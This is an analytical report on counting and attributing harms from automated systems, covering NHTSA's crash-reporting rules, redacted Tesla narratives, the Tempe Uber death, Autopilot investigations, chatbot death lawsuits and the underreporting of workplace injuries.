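| Another car bumps the stopped robotaxi, $300 damage | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Months with nothing to report | – | 4 | 0 |
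| **Total** | **20** | **48** | **14** |

Under the 2023 rules, each crash that sent someone to a hospital required four reports, because both companies had to file one within a day and an updated one on the tenth day. The rule change cuts the total by 71%, from 48 reports to 14, although the robotaxis are as safe as before.

Removing duplicates and empty reports corrects most of this. The old files then have 20 crashes and the new ones 14, still a fall of 30%. The six missing crashes are the minor bumps, which no identifier can recover. To compare the two periods fairly, an analyst would have to remove similar bumps from the older data, or count only outcomes that every version covers in the same way, such as deaths, trips to hospital and air bag deployments. Counting only those outcomes gives the fleet two serious crashes in each year, which is no improvement.

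The real files have the same break in June 2025. NHTSA keeps the older reports in a separate archive, and a chart that joins the older and newer reports without adjustment will probably make automated vehicles look safer from that month on.

### What companies can keep confidential

A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report as confidential business information:

- the version of the automated system
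- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work
- the narrative, a written description of the crash

To withhold words in the narrative, the company must put them in brackets and send NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. The agency then keeps the material out of the public files until its chief counsel rules on the request. NHTSA publishes the other fields, apart from personal information.

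The narrative can change how a reader understands the rest of a crash report. The blog Motorhead, which is critical of Tesla, describes five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). According to the blog, Tesla recorded its own system as engaged in all five, and in two of them only the narrative revealed that a remote operator, rather than software, was driving.

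Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from May 2026, argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the details of a crash on a public road. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked as confidential. The law protects real trade secrets, but the direction a car was travelling and what it hit hardly qualify. The rule on brackets already allows a company to hide a technical detail while leaving the rest readable. Waymo's Atlanta narrative, for example, omits the day and the street names but still explains the crash.

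### The dispute over burden and value

NHTSA made the 2025 changes largely to save companies work. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often did not follow up for several days. Companies tended to contact NHTSA directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway, as Waymo did on the day of the Santa Monica crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes confused the agency's staff, who could not always tell that they already knew about a crash.

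These are good reasons for a defect investigator. After reviewing thousands of reports, NHTSA believes that minor bumps rarely help it find a defect. A longer deadline doesn't harm a count of crashes, but the damage threshold does, because it removes real crashes from the record.

The argument resumed in 2026, when the three-year approval that NHTSA had received in March 2023 was due to expire. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this. NHTSA asked for another three years and received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most of the 14 supported renewal. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, noted that the order is "currently the only" national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles (IIHS 2026).

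NHTSA estimated that the order would take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version, at a labor cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the estimate covers only the crashes companies report, while companies must check every crash they hear about to find those. To indicate how many crashes that might involve, it cited the roughly 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year that manufacturers had submitted under an older reporting system.

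The Alliance is right that NHTSA's estimate leaves out this work, but including it may not raise the total much. NHTSA says its analysts need about 15 minutes to review most reports. If a company needed the same time to check each of 18,000 claims, that would add 4,500 hours, or about 23%, and bring the total cost to around $3 million. Difficult cases would take longer, and the number of claims will grow as more cars have Level 2 systems. The Alliance says about half of new 2025 model-year vehicles were available with one common form of the technology.

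The Alliance also wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order because the driver must stay attentive and in control. It argued that the agency would still have customer complaints and the older reports. But the older reports are quarterly, do not identify which vehicles had Level 2 systems, and cover a death only if somebody outside the company has alleged a defect. They are a poor substitute for a report within five days that records whether the system was in use. NHTSA kept Level 2 in the order and said that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

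Another proposal was to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with European rules. At 60 miles per hour, the window would then cover the last 440 feet before a crash instead of the last half mile. NHTSA declined, partly because the change would make new reports harder to compare with old ones. The Alliance had a stronger point about the $1,000 threshold. A minor bump can easily cause more damage than that to a car with expensive sensors, so the same bump could count for one robotaxi and not for a cheaper one. More crashes will also pass the threshold as repair prices rise. The Alliance wanted to exclude minor damage altogether, which would leave even more crashes out of the record.

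Consumer Reports supported renewal but thought the definition of notice let companies avoid learning about crashes. It cited the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later and of the other from NTSB investigators after a month, although it was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system. Consumer Reports proposed that any company with the technical means to detect a crash be required to find and report it. That would probably make the record more complete. Reported crashes would also rise with no change in safety, the reverse of what happened in the robotaxi example, so NHTSA would need to mark the date of the change clearly.

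Other commenters asked for near misses to be reported, for independent checks of the reports, or for the number of miles each fleet had driven. NHTSA refused all of these requests. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it was not currently meant to support like-for-like comparisons between technologies. In May 2026, the agency decided to keep the order unchanged.

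The order remained in use in late 2026, and Waymo was still citing it in reports of crashes that September. By its own terms, it lasts three years from April 24, 2025. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* gives an expiry date of April 2026, which probably comes from the 2023 version. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Mondaq article gave November 2025 as the expected date for a proposal, but the agency was still planning one in May 2026. The law firm Sidley says the proposal may widen the reporting requirements, which would again break the series of crash data.

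### The latest counts

The best official count of ADS crashes comes from NHTSA analysts. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 unique crashes in which an ADS had been in use within the 30-second window. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) states that the count covers July 2021 to June 2025 and that the analysis makes no safety claims. Almost all of these crashes fell under the older, broader rules, so adding later crashes to the 1,493 would combine counts made under different rules.

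NHTSA's request for renewal gives a much larger figure of about 5,425 expected reportable ADS crashes a year, more than three and a half times as many as the analysts found in four years. Fleets have grown quickly, but Motorhead found only a little over 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, since 2021. The 5,425 is an estimate for planning paperwork, not a count of crashes. NHTSA also expects 3,704 Level 2 reports a year. It first called this a high-end estimate, but said in May 2026 that it matched the number of reports arriving.

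More recent figures cover single companies. Motorhead used NHTSA's files to count 950 crashes between January and September 2026 in which an air bag deployed in a Tesla using Level 2 assistance. Of these, 536 were on highways and 414 on other roads, and both numbers had more than doubled in a year. Tesla's robotaxis had 43 crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, including 24 with no safety monitor in the car. These counts come from a critic of the company. They don't establish that Tesla's systems are more dangerous than anyone else's, because they aren't adjusted for miles driven and Tesla may hear about more of its crashes than other carmakers do.

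In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal crashes in NHTSA's filings. Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's two driver-assistance systems, had reportedly been in use in each. Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. Deaths need particular care because the system's role in some Tesla deaths is in dispute, and a report to NHTSA does not settle it.

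The files are also better suited to counting fatal crashes than deaths. Companies enter the highest injury severity alleged, so a crash that killed three people gets the same entry as one that killed one. The dead may include people in other cars. The current data come in three files, for ADS, Level 2 and cases where the type of system is unknown. A total requires searching all three, because NHTSA leaves the unknown cases out of its charts and companies have sometimes given the wrong type. It also requires adding the archive and removing duplicates. The result is best described as "fatal crashes reported with a system in use within 30 seconds".

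### California's collision reports

California has its own, older record than NHTSA's. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has long required companies with a permit to test automated vehicles on public roads to report, within 10 days, any collision that caused property damage, injury or death. The reports include collisions while a person was driving the test vehicle. They do not cover ordinary cars with Level 2 assistance.

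California's rule has no damage threshold, so it would capture all 20 crashes in the robotaxi example if the fleet were testing there. The current federal order would capture 14. But California's files would also include crashes that NHTSA's files exclude because the automated system was not in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Adding the two totals would count many crashes twice, so an analyst who combines the files must match individual crashes and check whether the system was in use.

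In April 2025, the department proposed broadly revising its rules for automated vehicles, including what companies must report, so analysts should also check which rules applied on the date of each crash. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA describes replacing a "patchwork" of state laws as a key aim, and the Alliance wants a national system that bars states from requiring their own reports. Such a ban would save companies work, but it would also remove one of the few independent ways to check whether crashes are missing from the federal files.

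## Assigning an event to the machine, its user or someone else

NHTSA's files establish that an automated system was in use shortly before a crash. Readers easily take that to mean that the system caused the crash, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence. A record of harm can run together five separate claims about a machine:

| Claim | What it means | What establishes it |
|---|---|---|
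| Fitted | The vehicle had the system installed | Build records |
| Switched on | The system was running during the event, or within a stated period before it | Logs from the vehicle |
| Involved | The machine's movement or position was part of the events that led to the harm | Video, police reports, witnesses |
| Contributed | With a better system, or without the system, the harm would probably have been avoided or milder | A reconstruction of the event |
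| Legally at fault | The law holds someone responsible | A verdict, a guilty plea or an admission of liability |

Legal fault always belongs to a person or a company, because nobody can sue or prosecute software. The other claims don't always imply one another either. If a passenger has a fatal heart attack in a moving robotaxi, the system is on but probably not involved. A system can also contribute while it is off, if the driver wrongly believes it is on. A robot can be involved without power too, as in Layne's rule on falls from switched-off robots.

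### Whether the car had the system and was using it

Official data on automated vehicles can include crashes of vehicles that had no automated system. In October 2022, Fortune (2022) reported on 11 new deaths in NHTSA's files on automated vehicles, one of which involved a Ford pickup. Ford said that it had to report fatal crashes quickly and had later found that the truck did not have Ford's partially automated system.

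For several years before the 2025 amendment, NHTSA charted a crash as an ADS crash if the company had reported that the vehicle was equipped with an ADS, whether or not the ADS was in use. NHTSA now charts crashes by the system in use before the crash. If a test car with an ADS crashed while its driver was using only Level 2 assistance, the crash would previously have gone in the ADS chart but would now be grouped with the Level 2 crashes.

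Companies have also filed Level 2 systems as ADS and the reverse, and in 2026 NHTSA was still working with them to correct the data. These errors distort the totals, and they can also make a death seem to involve an inattentive driver when there was none, or no such driver when there was one. A field for the type of driver helps to catch such mistakes. For example, a privately owned Tesla with a "consumer" driver probably doesn't belong in the ADS file, since the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to the public is still a Level 2 system.

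The form's wording also affects which system a crash is assigned to. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields companies filled in before the amendment. Companies had to enter the highest-level system engaged at any time in the 30-second window, so if a car switched from an ADS to Level 2 assistance 20 seconds before impact, the correct entry was still "ADS".

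Death totals for a whole car brand are even weaker evidence about its software. Tesla Deaths' *Digital record of Tesla crashes resulting in death*, a public list based on news coverage, listed 772 deaths through October 2025 and linked 65 of them (8%) to Autopilot. The total includes anyone who died in a crash involving a Tesla, whether or not the Tesla or its driver was at fault.

### Three minor robotaxi crashes

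In the Atlanta crash of September 2026, the Waymo car meets the first three tests because it had an ADS, the ADS was on, and it was one of the two cars that collided. Nothing in the narrative suggests that it contributed to the crash, since it was stopped at a red light when the other car hit it from behind. But Waymo wrote the narrative, so an investigator would still want to see video before ruling out a cause such as a sudden stop.

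A Tesla robotaxi crash in Dallas the same month is less clear. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces Tesla's report that the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders inside. One rider later said they had sought medical care, and the crash went into NHTSA's data as a minor injury with hospitalization. The ADS was driving, and no other road user was involved. An investigator deciding whether the ADS contributed would need to know how large and visible the pothole was, and whether a careful driver would have slowed down or steered around it. They would also need a medical record establishing that the rider was hurt and that the jolt caused the injury. Even if the ADS did contribute to an injury, most of the legal fault might belong to whoever was responsible for the road.

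The third crash involved a remote operator, a person who can drive the car from somewhere else. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla that had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. The operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. The operator was driving only because the car had stopped and needed help, so the software arguably contributed as well. Tesla entered the driver as "remote", which Walford says it had not done in two earlier crashes of this kind. Readers could not have told from that entry alone who was driving, because NHTSA's definitions for the older form apply "remote" to anyone outside the car who is "capable of providing remote driving, fallback, and/or assistance", even if they did nothing.

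Those two earlier crashes were among 17 whose narratives Tesla first withheld and then released in 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces all the narratives. In eight crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six. In five, the software steered the car into a stationary object such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck. A remote operator was driving in two. Of the last two, one involved a dog and the other a tyre punctured by uneven pavement. Tesla reported that the ADS was on in all 17, but a reader looking for software errors would start with the five collisions with stationary objects.

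### The death in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, is the best-documented test of the five claims. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo SUV in which Uber had installed its own experimental automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes when Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

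Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

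Nobody disputes that the system was fitted, on and involved. On contribution, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It also listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works
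- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

This statement leaves out the software's failure to recognize a pedestrian. The report describes that failure elsewhere, as a limitation whose risks Uber had not managed properly. Someone who coded the death from the probable cause alone would therefore classify it as human error.

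There are good reasons to count the machine as well. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber was assessing its own product, but its claim bears directly on whether better software could have prevented the death. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. If both are right, fixing either failure might have saved Herzberg's life, so both contributed. A database that makes its editors choose between "machine" and "human" would omit one of them. If it allows both, the two categories will add up to more than the number of deaths, and readers need to know not to add them.

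According to Fortune (2019), a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. LAist reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment about five years after the crash and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal case dealt with criminal liability, whereas the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages. Vasquez's conviction doesn't mean that the software played no part in the crash.

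### When the driver is formally responsible

Vasquez was employed as a supervisor. In a car with Level 2 assistance, the ordinary driver has that job and is formally responsible at all times. When NHTSA expanded its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it rejected attributing every Level 2 death to the driver on that basis. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect in the system, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

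NHTSA had studied 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, well within NHTSA's 30-second window. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. Detailed data from 11 of the crashes showed that no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although all of them had their hands on the wheel. They apparently passed the car's attention check without paying enough attention to avoid the vehicle ahead, which suggests that the design of the check was partly responsible, along with the drivers.

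Other crashes can't be clearly classified as happening with the system switched on or off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 55 crashes in which the driver seems to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while its cruise control kept running. Of these, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

A similar argument followed a 2026 crash in which a Tesla Model 3 ran off a street and into a brick house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside. According to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026), a driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged. Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice president, replied on X that the car was going 73 mph and that the driver "manually overrode self-driving". A month later, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal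 crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the NTSB had confirmed an override, apparently in the same case. An override is strong evidence that the driver had taken over at least part of the driving, but it doesn't establish why. The driver could have acted deliberately, by mistake or in reaction to something the car did.

### How the death count changes with the rule

Data from NHTSA's investigation can also be used to apply different rules to the same set of crashes. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For the 446 that happened by August 2022, it published the number of deaths in each category. The table starts with all the crashes in the set and removes one group at a time.

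| Crashes still counted | Fatal crashes (all 956) | Deaths (first 446) |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot allegedly switched on | 29 | 18 |
| Without those where Autopilot was not fully on, or that were unrelated | 22 | 13 |
| Without those where another vehicle was at fault | 18 | 13 |
| Without those with too little information | 14 | 10 |
| Without those involving a test version of Full Self-Driving | 13 | 10 |

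Counting only the crashes to which Autopilot "contributed", instead of all those in which it was "allegedly switched on", cuts the deaths in the first 446 crashes from 18 to 10. In the full set, 13 fatal crashes meet the narrower test. They killed 14 people, and in each one the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot "played an apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes. It attributes the misuse to a mismatch between how much driving Autopilot did and how little it did to keep drivers attentive. By then, Tesla had recalled all its cars with Autopilot to improve the warnings.

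The 13 is a minimum. NHTSA had too little information to judge four fatal crashes, and if Autopilot contributed to all of them, the total would be 17. Excluding the four crashes in which another vehicle was at fault is also debatable, because Autopilot could still have contributed to them. More than one party can contribute to a death, as in Tempe. Counting those four as well would give 21.

Anywhere from 22 to all 29 could meet the "switched on" test. The exact number is unknown because NHTSA put crashes without full use of Autopilot in the same group as unrelated crashes.

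### Fatal crashes with redacted narratives

NHTSA reached those judgments using Tesla video and data logs that the public rarely sees. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by an electric-car news site, found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla also nearly always withholds the other two items that companies may keep confidential. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. The missing information affects more crashes each month. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted a record 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal.

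Electrek's journalists tried to identify the fatal crashes from the details that remain in the public files, including the city, month, vehicle, road type, speed and time of day. They converted the time from UTC to local time, compared it with the time police had given, and checked that no other crash that month matched. Tesla had reported a fatal collision between a Model X and a motorcycle in Moraine, Ohio, at 00:09 UTC, or about 8:09 p.m. local time. Police had put a motorcyclist's death there at around 8:15 p.m., and Electrek found no other fatal motorcycle crash in the town that month. News reports had described the car only as a sedan.

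By October 15, 2026, the journalists had matched nine fatal crashes. None of the original news coverage had mentioned driver assistance. Tesla marked the system as "verified engaged" in eight of the crashes and only as "reported" engaged in the other, in Pattonsburg, Missouri. The matching method is convincing for a small town with one fatal crash in a month, but it would work less well in a large city and can't find a crash that no newspaper covered.

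The matches establish that a system was on. In Clute, Texas, police had suggested that the driver of a Model 3 might have had a medical emergency, while Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged at 104 mph. Electrek argues that neither account can be complete. Both may be accurate, though, and the withheld data might explain how they fit together. Electrek also infers that the drivers in two crashes were using Full Self-Driving, based on a left turn in one and a missed stop sign in the other. That inference is plausible but less certain than the matches.

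In a data file, two of the nine crashes look much like the Waymo crash in Atlanta, with a system on, a speed of zero and damage to the rear. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two 2020 Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. Unlike the Waymo, which had stopped at a red light, these cars were in a place where a car should not normally stop. The software may have misjudged the road or stopped because the driver was unresponsive, or the car may have broken down. Electrek reports that Florida troopers did not know why the car there had stopped. An analyst who automatically excluded cars hit from behind would miss any contribution by the system.

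Tesla says it withholds these details because they are confidential business information. It has argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if they became public, because competitors could use them to assess its progress. In a separate investigation, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) relied on the freedom of information exemption for trade secrets and commercial information. The confidentiality argument is somewhat persuasive for software versions, which could help a rival trace how quickly Tesla is improving. But Tesla weakened it by releasing the 17 robotaxi narratives, most of which made its software look better than the total alone had.

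### Deaths after chatbot use

The same five questions apply to lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied causing the death and pointed to the boy's earlier suicidal thoughts and the chatbot's repeated advice to seek help.

Some of the evidence is better than in a car crash, because a company's logs can show when a person used the chatbot and every word it produced. But a crash has a moment of impact from which to count back 30 seconds, and there is no agreed equivalent for a conversation. A rule that includes any use in the last year of a person's life will give a much higher total than one that includes only the last day. Because so many people use chatbots, many of those who die by suicide will have used one recently, whether or not it affected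 them.

The main difficulty is determining whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Engineers can calculate where a car would have stopped if it had braked four seconds earlier, but nobody can calculate how the last months of someone's life would have gone with a different chatbot or none. Longer reporting forms or fuller logs would not fix that. A jury may have to decide, using expert testimony and a legal standard of proof, and a settlement would leave the question open. Estimates of how often chatbots have harmful conversations don't show whether one contributed to a particular death. A database can record what the chatbot wrote and when, and list its contribution as an allegation, naming whoever made it.

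### Recording involvement first

The main reason to record involvement first is that it can be established sooner than contribution. A company can often confirm within days that its system was on and its car was in the crash. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its findings on Tempe, and NHTSA took two years and eight months to finish its Autopilot investigation. If NHTSA had recorded only crashes to which the system was proven to have contributed, it would not have had 956 crashes to search for a pattern. The rule also prevents the company with the most to lose from deciding whether a crash is recorded, because the company must report it even if it disputes the details.

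Critics reply that the public will read involvement as blame, and they have evidence. While Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes, readers had only the total number, and Electrek later acknowledged that this number gave an incomplete picture. A headline about 29 fatal Autopilot crashes would have reported more than twice the 13 in which NHTSA eventually found that misuse of the system apparently played a role.

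Counting only proven cases would mislead people in the other direction, because crashes that nobody could judge would disappear from the count. A better system would give each of the five claims its own field, allow "not determined" as an answer, and publish the results together. For NHTSA's set, it would report 29 fatal crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on, at least 13 in which its misuse apparently played a role, and four with too little information to judge. Companies would also have to publish their crash narratives, because outsiders can rarely tell what the machine did without them.

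## Estimating how many cases were missed

Even a strict reporting rule misses events that nobody hears about. In the invented warehouse example, the company could not know its reporting fraction. Researchers can often estimate that fraction by comparing records that different people made of the same events. In some of these comparisons, employers had reported fewer than half of the serious injuries they were supposed to report.

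### Where cases drop out

A case has to get through several steps before an analyst can count it. Suppose that robots injure 1,000 warehouse workers in a year, with these invented losses along the way:

| Step | Share that get through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the injury | 90% | 900 |
| Someone links it to the robot | 80% | 720 |
| Someone reports it | 60% | 432 |
| The report contains a word the analyst searches for | 90% | 389 |
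| The coder files it correctly | 95% | 369 |

Most cases get through each step, but the final count includes only 37% of the injuries. Even if employers reported every injury they knew a robot had caused, the count would rise only to 616.

Cases lost early are the hardest to recover. A worker whose back hurts the day after jumping clear of a driverless cart may never connect the two, and a doctor may treat a broken foot without asking what caused the injury. Cases lost later still leave a document. If a report calls the robot a "material handler", a keyword search like Layne's will probably miss it, but a better search or a second coder could still find it.

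### Why deaths are missed less often than injuries

CFOI's staff can find a death through any of several documents, but national figures on non-fatal injuries come from a survey of employers, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. It samples about 230,000 workplaces and relies on employers' injury logs, which depend on each employer's understanding of which injuries are work-related. The survey also excludes the self-employed and farms with ten or fewer employees.

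CDC's *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data* points out that one omission can have a large effect because the survey is a sample. If a workplace in the sample stands for 50 similar ones and its manager leaves out one injury, the national estimate falls by 50.

Severity only partly explains why deaths are counted more completely than injuries. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, by Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences report that found the Bureau's estimates missed half of the deaths from acute injuries at work. The Bureau created CFOI in response, and the count of deaths is now better largely because CFOI uses several sources.

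Any single document can still be wrong. American death certificates have a box labeled "Injury at Work". In *Assessing the accuracy of the death certificate injury at work box*, Oliveri, Wang and Rosenman (2020) checked the certificates of 2,156 people whom Michigan's tracking programme had identified, from many sources, as dying of work injuries between 2001 and 2016. The box was marked "Yes" for only 1,576 of them (73.1%), and the share fell from 79.8% in 2001 to 63.1% in 2016. In the later years, about 93% of the "Yes" marks were correct, so the false ones were far too few to offset the missing ones.

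The decline could have happened even if certifiers were as careful as before. Manufacturing deaths, which are easy to recognize as work-related, fell from 15.5% to 8.9% of the total. The tracking programme may also have become better at finding deaths that the certificates missed.

After adjusting for industry and the worker's characteristics, Oliveri and colleagues estimated that certifiers marked the box correctly for 84% of machine-related deaths but only 61% of deaths in motor vehicle incidents. Deaths caused by robots in factories should therefore be among the easier ones to find, which supports Layne's view that the census included most of them. A delivery driver's death in a crash with an automated truck would be easier to miss, because a public road doesn't look like a workplace.

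### How many work injuries go unrecorded

To test the Bureau's survey, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues compared its confidential records with workers' compensation files in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. They matched people by details such as name, social security number, employer and date of injury, and counted cases with more than seven days away from work. The two sources together gave an average of 79,379 cases a year. The survey data alone gave 30,800, which means the survey missed 61% of the combined total.

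The same study also matched companies instead of people, using five databases, and by that method the survey included 74% of the cases. When a company appeared in several databases, the researchers assumed that its reports were about the same injured workers, knowing that this would make the undercount look smaller.

In *Unreported Workers’ Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries*, Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto estimated that employers in Washington State had reported 70% of compensation claims in the survey. The 30% missed isn't directly comparable with the 61% missed in Michigan, because it is a share of compensation claims, while the Michigan figure is a share of the cases in either source.

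Matching methods also affect the estimate, because a failed match looks like a missing case. Wuellner and colleagues used unemployment insurance data to link the records more accurately. Researchers also have to remove claims that the survey wasn't meant to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* describes keeping only claims that meet OSHA's recording rules and last beyond the waiting period for compensation.

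Employers have had to report severe injuries to OSHA since 2015, and Sanders and colleagues used these reports to find 77 robot accidents. The reports have a similar problem. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2018) cited an estimate by OSHA's former head that perhaps half or more of severe injuries went unreported.

Michigan made it possible to check, because its hospitals must separately report work injuries to the state. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, in *Evaluation of the characteristics of injured workers and employer compliance*, compared the two sets of reports for amputations from 2016 to 2018. Rosenman, Reilly and Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of the Characteristics of Workers Injured on the Job Requiring Hospitalization*, did the same for hospital stays:

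| | Amputations | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| Employers reported | 575 | 1,260 |
| Hospitals reported | 1,153 | 2,238 |
| Both reported | 362 | 611 |
| Known from either | 1,366 | 2,887 |
| Employers' share of known cases | 42.1% | 43.6% |

Neither share improved significantly over the three years. Employers with at least 250 workers reported about 68% of both amputations and hospital stays. Those with ten or fewer reported 18% of the amputations and 33% of the hospital stays. Unreported cases also matter for prevention. When inspectors visited 327 workplaces where amputations had happened, 179 still had the hazard that caused the injury.

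These results allow a rough correction to the count of robot accidents. Most industrial robots are in manufacturing, where Michigan employers reported 65% of the known hospital stays. If employers elsewhere reported robot accidents at the same rate, the 77 reported accidents would represent about 119. Rosenman, Reilly and Wang saw no reason to expect compliance to differ in other states. The true number could be higher, because the 65% leaves out hospital stays that neither employers nor hospitals reported, and the correction doesn't account for reports that didn't mention the robot.

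For all severe injuries, the correction is much larger. OSHA's *2024 Severe Injury Report Statistics* counted 9,034 reports from employers in the states that federal OSHA covers. If employers reported 43% of severe injuries, the actual number would be about 21,000.

### Crashes that police and carmakers never hear about

Official counts of ordinary car crashes are incomplete too. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., NHTSA, 2023) estimates that police records leave out about 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries and 60% of those with only property damage. To correct for this, an analyst would multiply the police count by about 1.5 for injury crashes and by 2.5 for damage-only crashes. A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers needs this kind of correction, because robotaxi companies have to report many minor scrapes that a human driver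 would never mention to the police.

Carmakers miss crashes as well, and some miss far more than others. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 crashes in which a Level 2 system was on and an air bag deployed. The first company's cars send it a signal after 90 of them. The second company's cars send no signal, but 15 owners complain, and ten of them mention that the system was on. NHTSA's files will probably contain 90 crashes for the first company and ten for the second.

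For this reason, NHTSA warns that the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes". It expects better information on ADS vehicles because they tend to have more advanced recording and transmission equipment. The ADS files are therefore probably more complete than the Level 2 files, which is another reason not to compare their totals.

Even with good telemetry (data the car transmits automatically), a company may learn within minutes that an air bag deployed but not whether anyone was hurt. The order doesn't require the company to investigate further, so if someone later died and nobody told the company, the crash could stay in the files without a death recorded.

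The most violent crashes can also destroy the equipment that would report them. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited reports that Tesla's automatic system had received no data after several fatal crashes for this reason. This could reverse the usual pattern in Tesla's automatic data, making the worst crashes the easiest to miss. NHTSA's count of fatal crashes is probably less affected, because a death usually brings police, reporters and sometimes a lawsuit, any of which would give the company notice.

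### Late and incomplete reports

Even a company with good telemetry can report late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had been required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them (NHTSA, 2025). It submitted many of the late reports in a single batch and the rest over time. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

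NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) followed in October and listed about 120 reports that may have been late. The agency asked Tesla about system outages, faulty communication modules in the cars, and a backlog of older data that Tesla had not been using to find reportable crashes. It also asked Tesla to explain the ways it said it had learned of the crashes, which included "Employee Verbal Notification" and "Data Privacy Request", so Tesla seems to have learned of some crashes only because someone happened to mention them.

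NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had reportedly blamed the crash on a drunk driver. Blaming the driver would not excuse a company from reporting an allegation that its system was on, but NHTSA's question doesn't establish that Tesla broke the rules.

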